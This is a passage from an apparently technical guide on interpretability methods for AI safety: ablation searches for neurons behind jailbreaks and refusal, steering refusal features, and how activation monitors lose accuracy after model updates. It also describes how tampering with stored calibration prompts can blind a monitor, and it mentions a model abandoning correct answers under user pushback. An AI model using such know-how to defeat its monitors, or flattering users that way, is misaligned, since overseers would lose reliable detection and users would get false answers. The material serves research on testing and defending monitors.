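| Outcomes changed by ablating the unit | Important units | Found by the group search |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 133 | 129 (97%) |
| 30% to 50% | 274 | 215 (78%) |
| 20% to 30% | 791 | 447 (57%) |
| All | 1,198 | 791 (66%) |

The search was also much better at finding units that a jailbreak depends on than units that prevent one. It found 79% of the units whose ablation stopped a jailbreak or made a correct answer wrong, but only 11% of those whose ablation caused a jailbreak or corrected a wrong answer. The search can find an important unit only if ablating the group that contains it has a visible effect. But ablating hundreds of units at once may ruin the model's arithmetic, which would hide a unit whose removal alone would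 have corrected the answer.

### Which features are easy to steer?

One screen for SAE features doesn't require running the model. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how crowded each feature is, meaning the average similarity between its direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours. They then steered features related to refusal and recorded the lowest steering strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points.

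Features in crowded areas needed weaker steering, probably because steering one feature also moves the model along similar directions. The rank correlation between crowding and the required strength was −0.55 at its strongest, in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and between −0.19 and −0.22 in Llama 3.1 8B. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, steering along one with a strength of 10 also moves the model by 4 along the other. This helps when the neighbours also promote refusal, and in Gemma 2 9B the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as the neighbours of other features.

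An engineer can use the ranking to choose which features to try first, but it was almost no help in predicting the actual strength needed. The ranking failed in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B. In Qwen3-8B, crowded features were more likely not to respond at all, and crowding did not predict the order of those that did. The researchers tested only increases in refusal.

They also left side effects for later work, although their explanation gives a reason to expect them. A crowded feature may be easy to steer because it moves many other features, including some unrelated to refusal. Duan's screen for side effects could therefore be a useful second step. Crowding was its best predictor in GPT-2, but other statistics worked better in Pythia and Gemma. When Duan switched to a Llama SAE with four times as many features, the predictions still worked, but using them to choose features avoided side effects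 less reliably. A team that replaces its SAE should repeat the screening.

### From 458,752 neurons to 200

A team can combine these methods in stages. Suppose it wants to find the neurons behind one behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons. A search through the labels returns 500, a quick screen leaves 200, and the team ablates each of these on 1,000 prompts. That takes 200,000 runs, compared with 459 million to test every neuron. At a thousand runs a second, it would take a little over three minutes instead of five days.

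Almost all of this saving comes from the labels. Ablating all 500 neurons would take about eight minutes, so the quick screen saves five minutes at the risk of discarding a neuron that matters. Perturbation probing scores every neuron in the model without extra computation, so the team could make better use of it by adding high-scoring neurons that the label search missed.

Each stage loses some of the neurons that matter, and the losses compound. If the label search finds 60% of them, the screen keeps 80% of those, and the ablation detects 90% of what remains, the team finds about 43 of every 100 neurons that matter. The team can easily calculate in advance how many runs it will save, but it can't see the 57 neurons it missed.

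### Estimating what the shortlist missed

A shortlist can miss an entire region of a model. For arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, Sovrano and colleagues compared the 50 units ranked highest by a gradient method with the 50 that had the largest measured effects in their group search. Two early layers contained 42 of the units with the largest effects, but none of the gradient method's top 50. The search could still find these 42 units because the gradient method had been used only to choose a very large set of candidates. A team that kept only the gradient method's top 50 would have missed all 42.

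One way to check for this is to ablate a random sample of the rejected neurons. If a share q of them matter, the chance that a sample of 300 contains none of these is

(1 − q)³⁰⁰

If about 1% of the rejected neurons had an effect, a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 5% of the time. So if none of the 300 shows an effect, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the rejected neurons have one. But 1% of 458,552 neurons is about 4,600, or 23 times as many as the team kept. Testing the sample also takes 300,000 runs, more than testing the shortlist.

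With random sampling, it is very hard to rule out that a few important neurons were missed. In Qwen3-4B, a random sample of 300 neurons would have only about a 4% chance of including even one of the 50 refusal neurons. To be confident that no more than 50 important neurons remain in the Llama example, the team would have to ablate about 27,500 of the rejected ones, which would take 27.5 million runs.

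*AtP* (2024), a paper about a fast gradient screen, proposes testing random subsets of the rejected components instead. The screen can miss a component when the component's positive and negative effects cancel out, or when attention is so strongly fixed on one token that small changes make no difference. If the team ablates 300 random groups of 100 neurons and finds no effect, it has covered 30,000 neurons in the same number of runs, and the limit falls from 4,600 important neurons to about 46.

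This much better limit assumes that any group containing an important neuron shows a visible effect. MechaRule's results show that this assumption can fail badly. Neither kind of sample rules out neurons that matter only in combination, such as two that compensate for each other, unless both happen to be in the same group. The estimate of 46 is therefore optimistic.

### Testing a monitor, and testing it again

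Before using a monitor, the team should measure its hit rate on labelled harmful examples and its false alarm rate on ordinary traffic. It doesn't need to run an ablation. Both measurements take one run per example, so they will almost always stay under the limit in the decision rule. For dangers without real examples, d may be very low, so the team shouldn't rely on the monitor alone even if it passes.

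Updating the model can undo these results. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts would raise an alert. They then switched to a newer version of the model without changing the probes or thresholds. When they replaced the base version of Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A service with a million harmless requests a day would get about 151,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000.

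The probe's AUC fell by less than 0.006 in the same update. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUC stays the same because the order doesn't change, but many more harmless prompts exceed the old threshold. Between two instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, the hit rate instead fell from 74% to 37%, and AUC again barely changed. Across 18 combinations of update and dataset, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one.

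Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that some updates also damage the ranking. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only about 2% after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Probes for Qwen2.5-3B lost 8 to 10 points of AUC after the model was trained on refusals, but showed no comparable drop after quantization alone. A team with many monitors could test the most fragile kind first. In Duan's experiments, large drops occurred in 57% of the cases for privacy monitors but only 8% for refusal monitors.

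All these experiments used trained probes, but a monitor on a labelled neuron or feature also has a fixed threshold and could fail in the same way. Reading the label would not reveal the failure, because the explainer generated it from the old model's activations.

The false alarm rate is easy to repair. When Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold, the rate returned to within 4% of its target on average. The hit rate is harder to repair because the team needs labelled harmful prompts to measure it after the reset. The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. If someone replaces ten of 1,000 with the harmful prompts that score highest, those ten fill the 1% of stored prompts that the new threshold is allowed to flag. The threshold is then so high that the monitor catches fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

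Another repair converts the new model's activations into the old model's format before the probe reads them. Engineers can fit this conversion by running the same unlabelled prompts through both models. It repaired all 111 damaged cases by Duan's criterion, which was based on AUC. But when Shire and Kim tried two such conversions, one left the false alarm rate too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case, and the other did so in about half of cases. A team that uses this repair should still reset the threshold afterwards and measure the hit rate again.

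### Testing the whole mask

A mask usually justifies the most demanding test. Labels are least reliable about outputs, so p is high, and a mask that doesn't work may lead a team to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Ablating the units one at a time helps the team choose them, but before using the mask it has to switch off the whole set and read the model's answers to new prompts, including disguised requests. It should also compare the results with those from random masks of the same size.

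The test has to include behaviour that the model should keep. On Qwen3.5-2B, Liu and colleagues found 20 neurons that affected whether the model abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it. The model did this in 37% of 30 conversations before they ablated the neurons and in none afterwards. But when they ablated the top ten of the neurons they had found, the model also went from correcting 52% of false claims to correcting none. Testing only for flattery would have missed this loss. The neurons apparently made the model reconsider statements, whether or not they were true.

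After any fine-tuning, the team should repeat the whole test, not just check whether the masked neurons' own weights have changed. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. All of the weight changes above their threshold were in the attention layers and none were in the 50 neurons they had linked to refusal, yet the refusal gap had grown from about 4 to about 16. The training seems to have changed how strongly other parts of the model activated these neurons.

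### Leads

When a label is used as an investigator's lead, the formula can give a negative result. Suppose only one label in five is right, opening a wrong one loses 1 unit of value, and opening a right one gains 50. A screen with d = 0.9 and a = 0.1 would save an average of 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72 units per label and lose 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 = 1. Even if the screen took no effort to run, it would do more harm than good by occasionally discarding a valuable lead, so the investigator should open them all.

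A lead from a label needs testing before anyone acts on it, for example by accusing the model of deception or retraining it. Investigators can check it independently with a method such as a prompt experiment, which is easy to repeat after a model update to see whether the cause is still there. They also have to repeat any search that found nothing, because the update may have introduced a behavior the old model didn't have.
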